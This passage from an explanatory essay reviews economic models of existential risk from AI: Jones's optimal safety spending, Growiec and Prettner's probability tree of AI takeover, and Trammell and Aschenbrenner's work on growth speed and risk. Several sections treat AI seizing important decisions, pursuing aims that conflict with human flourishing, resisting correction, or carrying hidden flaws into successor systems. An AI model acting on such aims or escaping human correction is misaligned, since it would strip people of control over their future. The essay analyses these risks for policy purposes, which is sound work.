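where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the remaining risk, and V is the value of the rest of a person's life in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 years of consumption. Even if η is only 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

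In the main calibration, the risk is 1% over a decade, no amount of spending can remove more than half of it, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation puts no value on future generations. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the best share rises to 29.5% of GDP. For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

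Jones then draws the uncertain inputs at random ten million times. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averages 8.1%, and it is at least 1% in 65% of the draws. It is zero in a third of the draws, because the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. With the other inputs at their main values, a risk of 0.1% would justify no spending.

Regulators have decades of practice in valuing a life, but the effect of spending is a guess, because nobody knows what share of the danger a year's GDP would remove or whether there are enough capable people to spend it on. The calculation is therefore a strong argument for finding out what works, but a weaker one for any particular budget.

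This model takes the time until the danger arrives as given. If it arrives in 20 years, people spend 10.2% of GDP a year on reducing the risk and are left with a risk of 0.62%. If it arrives in five, they spend 16.9% a year and are left with 0.78%, because they have fewer years to spend.

### From abundance to extinction

Growiec and Prettner replace the single risk with a tree of four events. AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives with probability p₁, takes over the important decisions with probability p₂, and has aims that conflict with human flourishing with probability p₃. If its aims are good at first, there is still a probability p₄ that it can't correct them when circumstances change. The chance of doom is

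p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

which is 19% if every probability is a half. If AI never arrives or never takes over, people survive with moderate growth. If it takes over with good aims that it can correct, they enjoy what Growiec and Prettner call cornucopia, with growth of perhaps 30% a year.

The next table gives the largest chance of immediate extinction that the planner would accept to get 30% growth instead of 1.75%, when the discount rate is 3%.

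| γ | Accepted chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

When γ is 1 or less, welfare has no upper limit, so enough consumption can make up for a large risk. When γ is 0.7, welfare in the good outcome grows faster than the planner discounts it, so its total value is infinite and any chance of that outcome outweighs extinction. Growiec and Prettner prefer a γ of 1.5, which is closer to most estimates of how people behave. With that γ, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the yearly danger kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would never build the AI.

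Much of the drop from 45% to 0.28% comes from how the paper values a life, though it looks like an effect of γ. The paper's tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as they need for life to be worth living. With a γ of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million using Jones's consumption figure, which is more than American agencies assign to a whole life. If a year of life were worth six years of consumption, as Jones assumes, the same planner would accept a risk of about 16%. Heads of AI companies have put the chance of doom at roughly 10–25%, so the planner would face a close decision about whether to build the AI, instead of easily refusing.

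Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, even with a γ of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because at 30% growth people would be back at today's consumption within seven years. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They are probably right, but the calculation gives the most that complete safety could be worth, and doesn't show that spending can achieve it.

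### When faster growth makes people safer

In these models AI is the only source of danger, so doing without it is perfectly safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts instead from a world that already has dangerous technology, such as nuclear weapons. Suppose society has to pass through a dangerous stage of technology, during which the chance of catastrophe is 0.5% a year. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is 22%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the total risk is 12%. If technology stops advancing during the stage, a catastrophe will happen eventually.

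This assumes that a safer stage exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that wealth could create one. In their model, the yearly risk is

δ = k × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people keep instead of giving up for safety, and k is a constant. Technology makes the world more dangerous if x stays the same (α is above zero), but people can more than offset this by giving up all the extra consumption it makes possible (β is above α). A poor society keeps everything, and the danger grows. As it gets richer, it has a more valuable future to protect and misses extra consumption less, so it buys more safety. Risk therefore rises and then falls, a pattern that economists call a Kuznets curve. The prospect of faster growth also makes people more careful now, because they have more to lose.

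In the model, risk falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. A high γ makes Jones's planner reluctant to gamble on AI, and it also makes a rich society willing to pay for safety.

The benefit of faster technological progress can be small even if the model is correct. In an example with γ = 1.5 and a current yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

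Thorstad, a philosopher, objected to a 2020 version of the model because it made consumption the source of danger, when new technology plausibly causes the worst risks, according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*. The later version answers this by making the danger depend on technology. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that someone who wants only to minimise total risk should prefer faster AI development if three conditions hold:

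- AI speeds up technology in general, protective technology included.
- The danger depends mainly on the level of technology, or rises not much faster than in proportion to the speed of progress.
- Policymakers make the best trade-off between consumption and safety.

They add that this has no bearing on how strictly to regulate the use of AI or on whether to slow particular kinds of AI.

The condition about policymakers looks the weakest. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, less than a millionth of world output. Spending has grown since, but the optimal amount in Jones's model averages 8% of GDP.

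Trammell and Aschenbrenner show what can go wrong if safety policy improves on a fixed schedule instead of responding to technology. Suppose the yearly risk is A × x, and x falls as 1/(1 + t)², where t is time in years. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the yearly risk shrinks fast enough that people have a chance of surviving forever. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, it shrinks too slowly and catastrophe is certain. Safety that depends on human checking, new laws or treaties could be like this, since none of these speeds up just because AI does.

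### A risk that rises with speed

The condition about speed matters just as much for a takeoff. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, yearly risk can be proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time society spends at each level of technology, so for a fixed safety policy, total risk is proportional to speed^(ζ−1). Faster progress therefore reduces total risk if ζ is below 1, makes no difference if ζ equals 1, and increases it if ζ is above 1.

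AI could plausibly have a ζ of 2. Suppose any new AI system may have a hidden flaw that people need three months to find, and that the chance of the flaw causing a disaster is proportional to the number of successors the system has helped build by then. Doubling the speed doubles both the number of new systems each year and the number of successors built before anyone finds the flaw, so the yearly risk quadruples. If AI also halved the time needed to find flaws, the yearly risk would only double.

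For Jones's planner with a γ of 2, this reverses the decision. Suppose AI brings 20% growth instead of 10%. If the yearly risk stays at 1%, g/δ rises from 10 to 20, and the planner uses the AI for 5.5 years, triples consumption and accepts a 5% chance of extinction. If the risk rises with the square of the growth rate, it becomes 4% a year and g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner refuses to use the AI. Under the same squared relationship, 5% growth would carry a yearly risk of 0.25%, and the planner would triple consumption over 22 years, again with a 5% chance of extinction.

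Slowing down has no downside in this example because Jones's simple model leaves out delay and other dangers. To add a downside, suppose that society will be safe once technology has advanced 20-fold. The next table compares three cases, each with a yearly risk of 1.1% when technology grows by 10% a year. In one, the risk is the same at every growth rate. In the other two, existing technology contributes a fixed 0.1%, and the rest rises in proportion to the growth rate or to its square.

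| Growth of technology | Years until safe | Total risk, same at every speed | Total risk, part rises with speed | Total risk, part rises with speed squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 81% | 36% | 19% |
| 5% | 60 | 48% | 30% | 19% |
| 10% | 30 | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| 20% | 15 | 15% | 27% | 46% |

Minimising total risk alone would mean going as fast as possible in the first two cases. In the last, the best speed is about 3.2% a year, the square root of 0.1%. Stopping is never best. Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly find, in the December 2025 version of the paper, that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. But measuring the danger at one speed wouldn't reveal which case applied, since the danger at 10% is the same in all three. A richer society might also buy enough extra safety for speed to help even when ζ is above 1.

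### What the planner cannot do

Most of these models leave out the chance to correct a mistake. Before seeing how the AI behaves, Jones's planner decides how long to use it, and can't stop after a warning. Growiec and Prettner include the AI's aims, but only as the probabilities p₃ and p₄, which are the same whether the economy grows by 5% a year or 40%. Faster growth therefore only makes the gamble more attractive. With a γ of 1.5, the accepted risk rises from 0.11% at 5% growth to 0.30% at 40%. In the models of companies racing to AGI and of Pinter's misaligned agents, by contrast, the chance of disaster depends on what the companies or agents do, but neither includes a takeoff that shortens the time for correction.

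Human control is also hard to value in these models. In Jones's models, a future in which people survive as rich but powerless dependants of AI counts as a complete success. Growiec and Prettner classify permanent disempowerment as doom and value it at zero, the same as extinction. Yet in cornucopia, their best outcome, AI has also permanently taken over the important decisions, and people do well only because its aims are compatible with theirs.
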